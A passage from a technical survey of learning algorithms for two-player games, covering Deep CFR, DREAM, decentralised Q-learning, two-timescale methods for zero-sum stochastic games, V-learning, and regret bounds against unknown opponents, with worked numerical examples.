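CFR's accumulated regrets can also serve as training data. Deep CFR, from 2019, stores sampled regrets from every iteration in a reservoir and trains a network to predict their average. A second network imitates the average strategy, as in NFSP. A variant called Single Deep CFR replaces the second network by saving the regret network from every iteration to disk, drawing one at random before each game and using it throughout. This reproduces the average strategy exactly, including the weights that the mixing rule requires, but requires more disk space.

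Both methods try several actions at the same point in a game, which requires a simulator that can return to that point. *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) removed this requirement. It plays each game once, with one action per decision, and corrects for the actions it didn't take by dividing by the probability of the action it took. With this correction alone, the estimates were so noisy that the method performed poorly.

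A second network, called a baseline, reduces the variance of these estimates by predicting each action's value. If the baseline predicts b for an action that has probability p, the action's estimate is b + (u − b)/p when it is taken and earns u, and b when it is not taken. Suppose an action has probability 0.1 and always earns 1. Without a baseline, its estimate is 10 when it is taken and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 3. With a baseline of 0.9, the estimate is 1.9 or 0.9. The average is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation falls to 0.3.

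Steinberger and colleagues report that, in Leduc poker and a shortened form of Texas hold'em, DREAM did better than earlier methods that don't use a simulator and was competitive with some that do. In theory, its distance from equilibrium depends on how accurately its networks fit the regrets.

In 2023 Meng, Ge and colleagues, in *Deep FTRL-ORW*, argued that such fitting errors build up. CFR computes each new regret from the player's own earlier strategies. If a network reproduces those strategies imperfectly, the error enters the next regrets, then the next strategy, and so on. Their method therefore computes each new strategy from the opponent's past play alone. At iteration t the player maximises

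(expected payoff against the opponent's average strategy) + (α/t) × (entropy of its own strategy)

Here α is a constant, and the entropy at each information set is weighted by how often play reaches it. This is a one-player problem that standard deep reinforcement learning can solve. An error in solving it at one iteration affects the problem at the next only through its effect on what the opponent faces.

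In a matrix game, the solution is a softmax of average utilities at a temperature of α/t, which is the same as a softmax of summed utilities. The method is therefore both smoothed fictitious play and exponential weights. In games with many steps, it obtains the averages by storing strategies. It saves each player's past networks and draws from them at random during training, so each player learns against the other's history.

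Meng and colleagues prove only slow convergence. They bound the Nash gap of the average strategies after T iterations by a constant times √(log T)/T^(1/3), plus a term for the reinforcement learner's error. Going from a thousand iterations to a million shrinks the first term about sevenfold, compared with about 32-fold for a method whose gap falls as 1/√T. In Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, their method had lower exploitability than other neural methods that don't use a simulator.

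### What training reads

These methods differ in how much they would still work if the opponent were a stranger whose actions the player couldn't see.

| Method | What the program stores | What training reads |
|---|---|---|
| Neural fictitious self-play | A network of the player's average strategy | Own states, actions and payoffs |
| Regret policy gradient | Only the current networks | Own states, actions and payoffs |
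| Neural replicator dynamics | Summed advantages, in the logits | Own states, actions and payoffs |
| Local no-regret learning | A regret minimiser in every state | The opponent's current strategy |
| DREAM | Sampled regrets and past networks | Both players' information, including private cards |
| Deep FTRL-ORW | Past networks of both players | Own states, actions and payoffs, against the opponent's past networks |

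DREAM needs the opponent's information because its baseline network takes in what both players know, which is the full history of the game in the games that Steinberger and colleagues tested. The network that determines the strategy takes in only what the player knows, so DREAM needs the opponent's information during training but not during play. Kash and colleagues also describe a version of local no-regret learning, based on Exp3, that uses only the payoffs of chosen actions, but they analyse it for one player and under the unrealistic assumption that the state to update is chosen uniformly at random.

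Deep FTRL-ORW uses no direct information about the opponent, but it requires an opponent that can return to its old strategies on request. This is possible in self-play but not against an outside opponent.

Even for methods that use only the player's own experience, most of the evidence comes from poker, where that experience includes every bet the opponent makes. The version of Goofspiel that Hennes and colleagues used is closer to play against an unobserved opponent, because both players bid at the same time and the bids stay hidden afterwards. Meng and colleagues also tested their method on phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players don't see each other's moves. It got higher payoffs than other neural methods without a simulator, but payoffs against particular opponents don't measure exploitability.

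## 2018 to 2026: learning values slowly and responses quickly in stochastic games

In a stochastic game, each utility a player records includes the player's estimate, at the time, of the next state's value, so an average of past utilities includes outdated estimates. From 2018 onwards, researchers addressed this by having players update their strategies quickly and their estimates of state values slowly. This approach led to some of the first proofs that two players who can't see each other's actions can reach an equilibrium of a stochastic game.

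### Outdated averages

In the repeated example, suppose column already plays its equilibrium strategy, choosing its first action with probability 0.414, while row still estimates the value of the state at 0. Row then records only immediate payoffs, which average 0.243 for its first action and 0.172 for its second, although the true value of each action is 0.343. Returning to the state is worth half of 0.343, or 0.172, to row. Row's second action always leads back to the state, while its first does so only 58.6% of the time, so ignoring the future lowers the second action's average more and makes row wrongly prefer the first.

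Later records correct this only slowly. If row records 100 utilities with the estimate at 0 and then 900 with the correct estimate, the two averages still differ by 0.007. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax then gives the first action a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.5 if the utilities were equal. Giving recent rounds more weight helps. With a step size of 1/c^0.9 at the cth visit, instead of the 1/c of a plain average, the first 100 records carry about 1.6% of the weight after 1,000 visits instead of 10%. But if the value estimate keeps changing quickly, even recent records are out of date.

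### Two speeds

If both players froze their value estimates, each local game would be an ordinary matrix game, which they could solve with smoothed fictitious play. They could then replace each estimate with the value of the game they had just solved, and start again. This is Shapley's value iteration, which gives 0.200, 0.284, 0.318 and so on in the example. Two-speed learning approximates it by updating values and strategies continuously, but moving the values in much smaller steps, so the players nearly solve each local game before it changes much.

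In 2018 Perolat, Piot and Pietquin proposed actor-critic fictitious play. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) describes it as a method for games that visit each state only once. Such a game has a last stage, where the local game is fixed because it doesn't depend on any future value. Once play has settled there, the local games one stage earlier stop changing too, and so on back to the start. The repeated example has no last stage, because the value of its only state depends on itself.

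In 2020, Leslie, Perkins and Xu handled recurring states in continuous time. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, explain that each player's strategy in this process moves gradually towards its best reply in the local game, while a value estimate shared by both players follows the average of the local game's payoffs so far. This average changes more slowly as payoffs accumulate, so the strategies can catch up with it.

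Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar's own method works in rounds, and each player keeps its own estimates. After row plays a and column plays b in state s, row makes two updates:

- It moves its belief about column's strategy in s towards b, as in ordinary fictitious play.
- For every pair of actions in s, it moves its estimate Q(s, a, b) towards r(s, a, b) + γ × (expected value of the next state), using a smaller step.

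Row values each state at the most it could earn in the local game there if column played as row believes. In each round, it plays its best reply in the current local game. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the beliefs converge to an equilibrium if every state keeps recurring, and they extend the result to players who don't know the payoffs or transition probabilities in advance. As in ordinary fictitious play, the beliefs are averages and the actions stay pure. Row has to see b after every round, so the method doesn't work with an unobserved opponent.

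### Local games that are only nearly zero-sum

The players' separate value estimates can be inconsistent, a problem that a shared estimate avoids. Suppose both players of the example start with value estimates of 0 and each believes that the other tosses a fair coin. Row expects to earn 0.5 from its best reply, and column expects to earn 0 from its own. In a zero-sum game the two values should add up to 0, but these add up to 0.5, the Nash gap of the two beliefs. At least one player is too optimistic until they reach equilibrium.

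These values then enter the next local game. If both players adopt them in full, row values the pair "row first, column second" at −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, while column values it at 1. The two entries add up to 0.25, so the local game isn't zero-sum. Robinson's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and fictitious play can cycle forever in games that aren't zero-sum.

A small change to the continuous-time argument for fictitious play shows why the mismatch disappears. Let R(a, b) and C(a, b) be row's and column's own entries in the local game, let x and y be the beliefs about row's and column's strategies, and let a and b be the current best replies. The players' combined expectation is W = R(a, y) + C(x, b). As the beliefs drift towards the best replies, W changes at the rate

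R(a, b) + C(a, b) − W

In a zero-sum game the first two terms cancel, and W, which is then the Nash gap, shrinks to zero. Here the two terms leave a remainder, so W shrinks only until it is no larger than the largest sum of two matching entries. The immediate payoffs cancel within each sum, leaving only γ times the expected mismatch between the two players' values for the next state. Since the players' values move towards the two parts of W, with γ = 0.5 a mismatch of 0.5 falls to at most 0.25, then to at most 0.125, and so on. The values start moving before W has finished shrinking, so the full proof allows for a reduction factor slightly larger than γ but still below 1.

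### Decentralised Q-learning

Sayin and colleagues removed the need to see the opponent in their 2021 paper on decentralised Q-learning. A player keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions in each state, an estimate v(s) of the state's value, and a count c of its visits to s. When the game is in state s, the player draws an action a from the softmax of q(s, ·) at temperature τ. Call the probabilities π. After receiving payoff r and seeing the next state s′, it updates both estimates, using the old figures on the right-hand side:

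- q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min{1, α/π(a)} × [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]
- v(s) ← v(s) + β × [ Σ π(a′) q(s, a′) − v(s) ]

The step sizes α and β and the temperature depend on c. The first update is individual Q-learning with the discounted value of the next state added to the payoff. The value v(s′) changes slowly, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the highest entry in the next state, which changes as fast as the entries themselves.

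Suppose row's estimates in the example are 0.3 and 0.1, its value estimate is 0.2, and the temperature is 0.1. The softmax gives the second action a probability of 0.119. Row plays it, receives 1 and returns to the same state, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. With α = 0.05, the step size is 0.05/0.119 = 0.42, and the action's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.52. With β = 0.01, the value estimate rises only from 0.2 to 0.2008.

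Capping the step at 1 prevents an estimate from overshooting its target, and would have prevented the runaway estimate in the earlier example of individual Q-learning. If every payoff is at most R in absolute value and every estimate starts within R/(1 − γ) of zero, the estimates stay within that range.

The convergence theorem requires both step sizes to shrink to zero while their sums grow without limit, and β must shrink faster than α. For example, α = 1/c^0.9 and β = 1/c satisfy these conditions. The players must also visit the states at comparable frequencies. With these step sizes, if one state comes up in 1% of rounds and another in 99%, then after 10,000 rounds the rare state's "fast" estimates change only about 1.6 times as fast per round as the common state's "slow" value.

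If both players use the method, Sayin and colleagues prove two results, each with probability 1:

- If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values, and a weighted average of each player's past strategies converges to equilibrium.
- If the temperature stops at a positive level, both end up close to their equilibrium counterparts, with an error bounded in proportion to that level.

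The proof treats the values as fixed while the estimates for each state settle. It then shows that these estimates converge to the utilities some opponent strategy would produce, as if the player held a belief about an opponent it can't see, and that the local games become zero-sum in the limit. The guarantee covers the player's average strategy but not the strategies it actually plays, so the player would have to store the average to use the guaranteed strategy. If the opponent instead settles on a fixed strategy that uses every action, the player's average strategy approaches a best reply.

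Both players follow the same rule at the same speed. Some earlier methods needed one player to learn more slowly than the other, so the players in effect had to agree on which of them would be slower.

### How slow the limits are

Sayin and colleagues tested the method on small random games with five states, three actions per player and a discount factor of 0.6. Over 20 runs, the value estimates approached the equilibrium values, and the two players' estimates eventually summed to about zero. The plots track values, so they don't directly show how exploitable the strategies were.

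With these settings, a realistic run can remain far from the limit. When α = 1/c^0.9 and β = 1/c, the fast step is only four times the slow one after a million visits. In the test where the temperature falls to zero, it starts at 0.07, is still about 0.066 after a million visits, and would take about 10^98 visits to halve. Exact convergence therefore holds only in the limit, and any real run ends near a Nash distribution.

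Stopping at a positive temperature is more practical, but the guaranteed accuracy depends heavily on the discount. With two actions per player and a final temperature of 0.01, value estimates are guaranteed to be within about 0.14 of the truth at a discount of 0.5, but only within about 2.9 at a discount of 0.9.

A value step of 1/c also makes learning slow. Even if the players in the example solved every local game perfectly, they would need about 50 times as many visits to reduce the remaining error in the value tenfold. In a state that always repeats, with a discount of 0.9, the same reduction would take ten billion times as many. The theorem also permits larger steps, such as 1/c^0.8 for the values and 1/c^0.6 for the estimates, which avoid this slowdown.

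### Value iteration with smoothed best responses

The results so far do not establish how long learning takes. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) gave the first bound on this time for players who respond to estimated utilities in this way. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis and corrected its main weakness.

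The method separates the two speeds into nested loops. During the inner loop, which lasts K rounds, each player keeps its values fixed and does the following in every round:

1. In every state, it moves its strategy a small step β towards the softmax of its current estimates.
2. It plays an action a from its strategy in the current state s, then sees the payoff r and the next state s′.
3. It updates q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ].

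After K rounds, each player sets the value of each state to Σ π(a) q(s, a), its estimate of what its strategy would earn there, and starts the next inner loop from where play left off. The inner loop is Leslie and Collins's two-timescale algorithm, except that β is a small fixed fraction of α instead of shrinking relative to it. The outer loop approximates value iteration. Both players have to end their inner loops at the same time, which takes a small amount of coordination that decentralised Q-learning doesn't need.

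This design makes the mismatch between the players' values easier to bound. Each new value is what the player's current strategy earns, so the immediate payoffs cancel when the two players' new values are added. This leaves γ times the expected old mismatch, plus the error in the estimates. Suppose row values the state in the example at 0.5 and column values it at 0, and both toss fair coins. They return to the state 75% of the time, so with perfect estimates the mismatch falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.1875. The 2021 proof showed that the mismatch eventually vanishes, and Chen and colleagues show how fast it does.

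### Why the first bound was not enough

*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) reports that about 1/ε² rounds are enough to bring the Nash gap down to ε, "up to a smoothing bias". This is the usual softmax bias, and removing it requires a low temperature. But at a low temperature the softmax may hardly ever try an action that looks bad, and the number of rounds needed grows as the smallest action probability falls.

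With two actions, payoffs no larger than 1 and a discount of 0.5, that probability could be as low as 1/(1 + e^(4/τ)), which is 0.018 at a temperature of 1 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at a temperature of 0.1. The guaranteed number of rounds therefore grows exponentially as the target gap shrinks. Learning may be faster in practice, because the actions played in an equilibrium have nearly equal utilities there and so keep substantial probabilities. But an action that looks bad because of an early error could go untested for a very long time.

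Chen and colleagues fix this by mixing a little uniform play into the softmax. They set the share of uniform play equal to the temperature, so with two actions and a temperature of 0.1, each action's probability is at least 0.05. Reaching a Nash gap of ε then takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound applies to the strategies in use at the end of training, not just an average.

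The exponent of 8 comes from the settings that keep each source of error below about ε:

- The temperature has to be of order ε, to limit the smoothing bias.
- The ratio β/α has to be of order ε³, so that the estimates can follow the changing strategies.
- The step α has to be of order ε⁵, to average out the noise in the payoffs.

Multiplying the last two gives a β of order ε⁸, and a strategy that moves in steps of this size needs about 1/β rounds to change substantially. Halving the target gap therefore multiplies the upper bound on the number of rounds the method needs by 256. Methods with other update rules have better exponents in matrix games. The step sizes depend on a target chosen in advance, so running the method longer doesn't improve the guarantee. The same bound applies to finding a best reply to an opponent with a fixed strategy, but Chen and colleagues say it is far from tight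 there, since the learner faces a one-player problem.

### The actor-dual-critic method

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin's method, published in February 2026, also stores a strategy but does without nested loops. The "actor" is the player's strategy, and the two "critics" are its action estimates and its state values. In each round the player makes three updates:

- Fast critic, for the state and action just played: q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + λ [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ] / π(a | s)
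- Actor, in every state: π(s) ← π(s) + α [ b(s) − π(s) ]
- Slow critic, in every state: v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) − v(s) ]

Here b(s) is the strategy that plays the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability δ it plays an action chosen uniformly at random. The player draws its actions from the actor, which is a running average of these near-best replies, much like the average in fictitious play. In round k the step sizes are 1/k^ρ for λ, 1/k^σ for α and 1/k for β, with ½ < ρ < σ < 1. In the long run, the estimates therefore move fastest, the strategy at an intermediate speed and the values slowest.

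Donmez and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, the strategies in use approach a set where neither player can gain more than

2δ M / (1 − γ)²

by deviating, where M is the size of the largest expected payoff. Their "Nash gap" is the larger of the two players' gains, not the sum, so it can be as little as half the Nash gap used elsewhere. They only summarise the zero-sum proof, since it closely follows the earlier ones. Their main new result is that the same updates also converge in games where all players receive the same payoff. A player can therefore use the method without knowing which of the two kinds of game it is in.

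The proof treats random exploration as part of the game, so that players sometimes play an action they did not intend. The players then reach an exact equilibrium of this modified game. In the example, exploration does not move play away from the original equilibrium. With δ = 0.1, a player who intends to play its first action 40.5% of the time actually plays it 41.4% of the time, which is the equilibrium probability. Exploration does move play away from the equilibrium in games where the equilibrium avoids certain actions, because the player has to keep trying them.

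The zero-sum experiment used random games with three states, three actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.8. With δ = 0.002, the theoretical limit on either player's gain is 0.1. Averaged over ten runs of ten million rounds, the measured gap fell below that limit, and the method did about as well as decentralised Q-learning. Donmez and colleagues measured the average of decentralised Q-learning's play because it stores no strategy.

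This is weaker support for the theory than it first appears. The proof relies on the critic learning more slowly than the actor, but the method worked in these games with a critic that took larger steps. Donmez and colleagues set the actor's step size α to 1/k^0.95 and the critic's to 10/k. At the end of the run, the critic's steps were still about 4.5 times as large as the actor's, and they would not become the smaller of the two until about round 10^20.

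### Which states the players must reach

A player that never returns to a state can't improve its estimates there. Every convergence result therefore needs some assumption about how play moves between states, and these assumptions differ more than the algorithms do.

| Method | What converges | What the game must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play in stochastic games | Beliefs about the opponent | Every state keeps recurring |
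| Decentralised Q-learning, positive final temperature | Values and average strategies, approximately | Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other |
| Decentralised Q-learning, temperature falling to zero | Values and average strategies | Every sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other |
| Smoothed best responses with exploration | Current strategies, to a chosen accuracy | Every pair of fixed pure strategies keeps visiting all states |
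| Actor-dual-critic | Current strategies, approximately | Any state can follow any other in one step, whatever the players do |

Littman's soccer game fails the last three conditions. Two players who always stand still never see most of the board, and no player can cross the board in one move. The game does meet the condition for decentralised Q-learning with a positive final temperature, since suitable moves lead from any position to any other. But that result puts no bound on how long learning takes. (Donmez and colleagues say that a weaker condition would do for zero-sum games, but that it would complicate their proof for shared payoffs.)

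*Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2026) relaxes the condition, requiring only one strategy that reaches the states within a bounded time and soon makes the starting state irrelevant. Random play would be a natural candidate in the soccer game. Players see only their own payoffs, and the time to reach an approximate equilibrium still grows polynomially with the accuracy required.

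Their algorithm smooths best responses with Tsallis entropy, a family of alternatives to the ordinary entropy that yields the softmax. Some members give actions that look bad far more probability than the softmax does. If two actions' utilities differ by 1 and the temperature is 0.01, the softmax gives the worse action a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while Tsallis entropy with an index of ½ gives it about 1 in 10,000. The smoothing can therefore provide the exploration that Chen and colleagues add separately.

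### A claim of convergence at one speed

In *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023) claim a more general result from a simpler method. Their players also can't see each other's actions, but they don't use separate slow values or a softmax. Each player chooses any strategy that puts all its probability on the actions with the highest estimates, and updates those estimates as in ordinary Q-learning. The theorem states that the estimates converge in every finite two-player game, zero-sum or not, and that their limit corresponds to a Nash equilibrium.

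The proof has a gap because it relies on the estimates converging whenever the squares of their successive changes have a finite sum, which is not always true. For example, a number that moves by 1/n at step n can go back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, although the squares of its movements add up to less than 1.65. Without a valid argument for convergence, the proof doesn't rule out the cycling seen in other independent learners.

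Even as stated, the theorem guarantees little about play. The strategies need only converge along a subsequence of rounds and could be anywhere in between. The rule also doesn't specify how to mix actions with equal estimates. Medhin and colleagues note that, if the payoffs don't depend on the state, the players may still learn different behavior in different states. The resulting strategies may not be an equilibrium of the underlying matrix game.

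The players in their random test game had mostly aligned interests, because the second player's payoff was 80% the first player's and 20% independent. The equilibrium they show for one of its states is pure. The test therefore provides little evidence about mixed strategies in zero-sum games. They also trained deep Q-networks with this rule on a grid game, in which both players can win, and on Leduc poker. They say the theorem doesn't cover these experiments.

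### Tables, not networks

The other proofs described here also concern tables. Their algorithms set step sizes from the number of visits to a state, or divide each update by an action's probability, and the proofs assume that updating one entry leaves all the others unchanged. In a network, an update in one state can shift the values in another that the player hasn't visited for a long time, which undermines the separation between slow value learning and fast response learning. Value iteration is also known to shrink errors only when each value can move freely to its target, and a network may be unable to represent the new values without distorting others.

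Sayin and colleagues mention one exception, a 2021 method by Guo and colleagues that allows fitted models instead of tables. It has a bound on how much data it needs, but requires the players to coordinate their updates. Donmez and colleagues leave the extension to large state spaces for future work.

Deep Q-networks have a rough form of two-speed learning, because the older copy of the network that computes their targets stays fixed for a while, much as Chen and colleagues' players freeze their values during the inner loop. But those targets use the highest estimate in the next state. To follow Chen and colleagues' scheme, a deep Q-network would also need a mixed strategy and would have to compute its values from that strategy.

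## 2020 to 2026: guarantees against an opponent who may do anything

Two-speed methods approach equilibrium when both players run them. This is useful for self-play, where one program controls both sides, but a player facing an unknown opponent needs a guarantee on its earnings that holds whatever the opponent does. In repeated matrix games, a low-regret algorithm such as Exp3 solves both problems, because it earns nearly the game's value against any opponent and the average play of two copies approaches equilibrium. In stochastic games, the two problems differ greatly in difficulty.

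Most research on these guarantees uses episodic games, which restart after H steps and in which rewards are not discounted. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Below, S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the learner and its opponent, and K is the number of episodes. A state's value depends on how many steps remain, so the learner keeps separate entries for each state at each step.

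### V-learning

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, introduced V-learning, and Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, turned it into a general recipe. For each state and step, the player keeps one value and runs one adversarial bandit algorithm. This is an algorithm, like Exp3, that sees only the payoff of the action it chose and still has low regret however the payoffs arise. Values start at the highest total the player could still earn, and strategies start uniform. On the tth visit to state s at step h, the player does the following:

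1. It draws an action from its current strategy for s, then sees the payoff r and the next state s′.
2. It updates the value: V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) + β ].
3. It gives the action and the total r + V(s′) to the bandit algorithm for s, which returns the strategy for the next visit.

The update doesn't use the opponent's action, because the player needs only its effects on r and s′. The bonus β keeps the values optimistic and shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so the player overestimates states it has rarely visited and tends to seek them out. V-learning therefore explores by itself, and its guarantee doesn't need the conditions on movement between states that the two-speed proofs impose.

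The step size is α = (H + 1)/(H + t). For H = 5, it gives these weights:

| Visit | Step size | Weight after five visits | Weight in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/210 (0.5%) | 20% |
| 2 | 6/7 | 1/35 (2.9%) | 20% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/10 (10%) | 20% |
| 4 | 2/3 | 4/15 (26.7%) | 20% |
| 5 | 3/5 | 3/5 (60%) | 20% |

A visit's weight is its step size multiplied by the fraction that each later update keeps. For the fourth visit, this is 2/3 × 2/5 = 4/15. In a long history, the older half of the visits carries about 1/64 of the total weight.

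The bandit algorithm can use the same weights. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that keeps an average loss for each action, where the loss is H minus the total r + V(s′). Before averaging, it divides the chosen action's loss by π(a) + η, where π(a) is the action's probability and η is a small number, and enters zero for the other actions. The next strategy is a softmax that favours actions with low average losses, so the player responds to an averaged utility history that favours recent entries. Adding η biases the estimates slightly but makes them less noisy. With η = 0.04, the loss of an action with probability 0.01 is multiplied by 20 instead of 100.

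The weights also limit how errors spread from later steps to earlier ones. An error in V(s′) enters V(s) and then fades as new visits replace it. Its weights over all later visits add up to 1 + 1/H, or 1.2 for H = 5, so five steps magnify it at most about 2.5 times. In a plain average, an error from the first visit has weight 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. These weights add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 visits, and the sum keeps growing with more visits.

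### Drawing a strategy from the history

V-learning's equilibrium guarantee applies to a strategy the player assembles from its learning history. To play it, the player first picks a past episode k at random. It looks up its visits to the current state before episode k and draws one using the weights above. It plays the strategy it used on that visit, then sets k to that visit's episode and repeats the lookup and draw at the next step. With H = 5 and five earlier visits, it plays the strategy from the most recent visit 60% of the time.

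V(s) depends on the player's value estimates for later states at the time of each visit to s, so the player moves back through its history to draw strategies that reproduce the play that produced those estimates. Apart from the bonus, V(s) is then correct on average for the strategy it draws.

The player has to store its strategies from every episode. Jin and colleagues also give a version in which values can only fall. This version produces an ordinary strategy with one set of probabilities per state and step, but the two players must exchange a little information after training because each needs to know when the other's values last changed.

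Bai and colleagues proved that V-learning reaches a Nash gap of ε within about H⁶S(A + B)/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where A and B are the two players' numbers of actions. Earlier bounds grew with the product AB, which is 10,000 if each player has 100 actions, while A + B is 200. Jin and colleagues reduced the bound to H⁵S max(A, B)/ε². Any method needs at least on the order of H³S max(A, B)/ε² episodes. Halving the target gap multiplies V-learning's bound by 4 and the bound for Chen and colleagues' smoothed best responses by 256, though the latter bound covers the strategies actually in use.

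Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) point out in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that these results include no regret guarantee for the learning phase. The results don't establish how much a player will earn against an unknown opponent.

### Why the best reply in hindsight is out of reach

The most ambitious goal against an unknown opponent is low regret relative to the best fixed strategy for a whole episode, rather than the best single action. Tian and colleagues prove that achieving low regret in this sense can take exponentially many episodes when the opponent's actions are hidden.

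Their example resembles a combination lock. Each step has two states, one on the path to a high final payoff and one off it. The right action in each state follows a fixed secret code of H bits, and a single mistake takes the player off the path for the rest of the episode. Before each episode, the opponent tosses a coin for every step to decide which state is on the path. The player sees a random sequence of states whether or not it has made a mistake, so it learns nothing until the final payoff shows whether all its choices were right.

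A fixed strategy that follows the code opens the lock every time. With 20 steps there are about a million codes, and the player can do little better than try them one by one. Regret is at least of order min{√(2ᴴK), K}, so it grows in proportion to K until K reaches about 2ᴴ.

The value of this game is much easier to achieve, because if the opponent changed the code at random before every episode, no strategy could open the 20-step lock more than about once in a million attempts. The player's regret comes from failing to exploit an opponent who keeps the same code.

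Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that regret can be of order min{K, 2ᴴ} even when the learner sees the opponent's actions and the opponent never changes its strategy, if that strategy depends on everything that has happened in the episode. Such an opponent can choose the next state based on the whole history, so the learner faces a problem whose true state is hidden. If the opponent instead picks at random, before each episode, from H strategies that depend only on the current state and step, the bound is smaller only by a factor of H.

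### If the opponent reveals its strategy

Low regret becomes possible if the opponent reveals its full strategy after each episode. The learner can then estimate what any of its strategies would have earned, including in states that play never reached. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm treats each strategy as a single action, adds up these estimates and draws its next strategy from a softmax of the totals. Its regret against the best strategy that depends only on the state and step grows as the square root of the number of episodes, even if the opponent's strategies depend on the full history.

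The method needs a great deal of computation because it has to evaluate every pure strategy. With ten states, five steps and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁵. The regret bound grows only with the logarithm of this number, which is about 35. Liu, Wang and Jin also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret in this setting. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent chooses at random from a small known set of strategies.

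Even when strategies are revealed, the learner can't always do as well as a strategy chosen in hindsight that uses the history of the episode. Suppose each player chooses between two actions for 20 steps, and the learner scores 1 if the two final actions match. Before each episode, the opponent picks its 20 actions at random. The learner averages 0.5 per episode, whatever it does. But over 100 episodes, the opponent's first 19 actions almost certainly differ each time, so a strategy written in hindsight could recognise each episode from those actions and match the final action every time.

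### Earning the value of the game

A more modest aim is to keep the learner's total shortfall from the game's value small. Researchers often call this shortfall Nash-value regret. Tian and colleagues showed that a version of V-learning can do this against any opponent without seeing its actions. They changed the step size to (GH + 1)/(GH + t), where a larger G gives recent visits more weight. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

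√(G H⁵ S A K) + K H / G

With G = 1, as in the original V-learning, the second term is KH, the most a player could lose, so the bound is useless. Bai and colleagues' proof for self-play relied on both players using the same algorithm. Raising G lowers the second term but makes the estimates noisier, which raises the first. The best choice of G gives a shortfall of order H²(SA)^(1/3) K^(2/3).

For a million episodes with ten states, two actions and five steps, the best G is about 7.4, which gives the latest of five visits 90% of the weight instead of 60%. The bound is then about 680,000, out of a possible 5 million. This is a weak guarantee for so many episodes, but it doesn't depend on the opponent's number of actions, so it also covers several opponents who conspire against the learner. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, which would be a problem for any method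 that keeps a table of them.

### Earning more from a predictable opponent

A player who mixes equally in rock-paper-scissors earns the value of the game but does not exploit an opponent who always plays rock. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a higher target, the empirical Nash value, which is the value the game would have if the opponent, in each state, could use only the strategies it actually used there. The table gives the payoff per round that each target requires against two opponents.

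| Target | Always rock | Rock for half the rounds, then paper |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the game | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical Nash value | 1 | 1/3 |
| Best fixed action in hindsight | 1 | 1/2 |

Against the second opponent, the best fixed action is paper, which wins half the rounds and draws the rest. A player can secure the empirical Nash value by choosing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which earns 1/3 on average against either rock or paper. The empirical Nash value gets closer to the ordinary value when the opponent uses a wider range of strategies.

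The February 2026 algorithm groups the visits to each state into epochs, each slightly longer than the last. In every epoch it starts a new bandit algorithm, using value estimates from the epoch before. If its payoffs fall too far below its optimistic estimates, it restarts from scratch. Over K episodes, its regret against the new target is of order √K for a fixed opponent and at most K^(2/3) for any opponent. If the opponent uses L strategies one after another, the regret is also at most √(LK). For a million episodes and three changes of strategy, this bound is 2,000, compared with 10,000 in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm works without advance information about how often the opponent will change strategy.

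### From K^(2/3) to √K

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) explains why this kind of V-learning can't achieve regret better than K^(2/3), and presents a different algorithm that can.

The difficulty is again outdated averages. Suppose a two-step game always passes through the same second state, where the learner has only one action. The opponent causes no loss there for 990,000 episodes, then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average rises only to 0.01 over those last episodes, so the estimates used at the first step add up to a loss of about 50, when the true loss is 10,000. Averaging only the latest W visits limits the loss from this lag to about W, but the estimates are noisier, which adds a loss of about K/√W over K episodes. The two losses are equal at W = K^(2/3), which makes each about 10,000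 for a million episodes.

The new algorithm keeps a huge collection of guesses instead of a separate average for each state. Each guess assigns a future loss to every state and has its own strategy, learned as if the guess were true. After an episode, the algorithm compares each guess's prediction for a state with the loss incurred there plus its prediction for the next state. It then reduces the weight of guesses that predicted too little loss. The learner plays a mixture of the guesses' strategies, with weights chosen in each state so that no opponent can make the true loss much larger than the predicted one.

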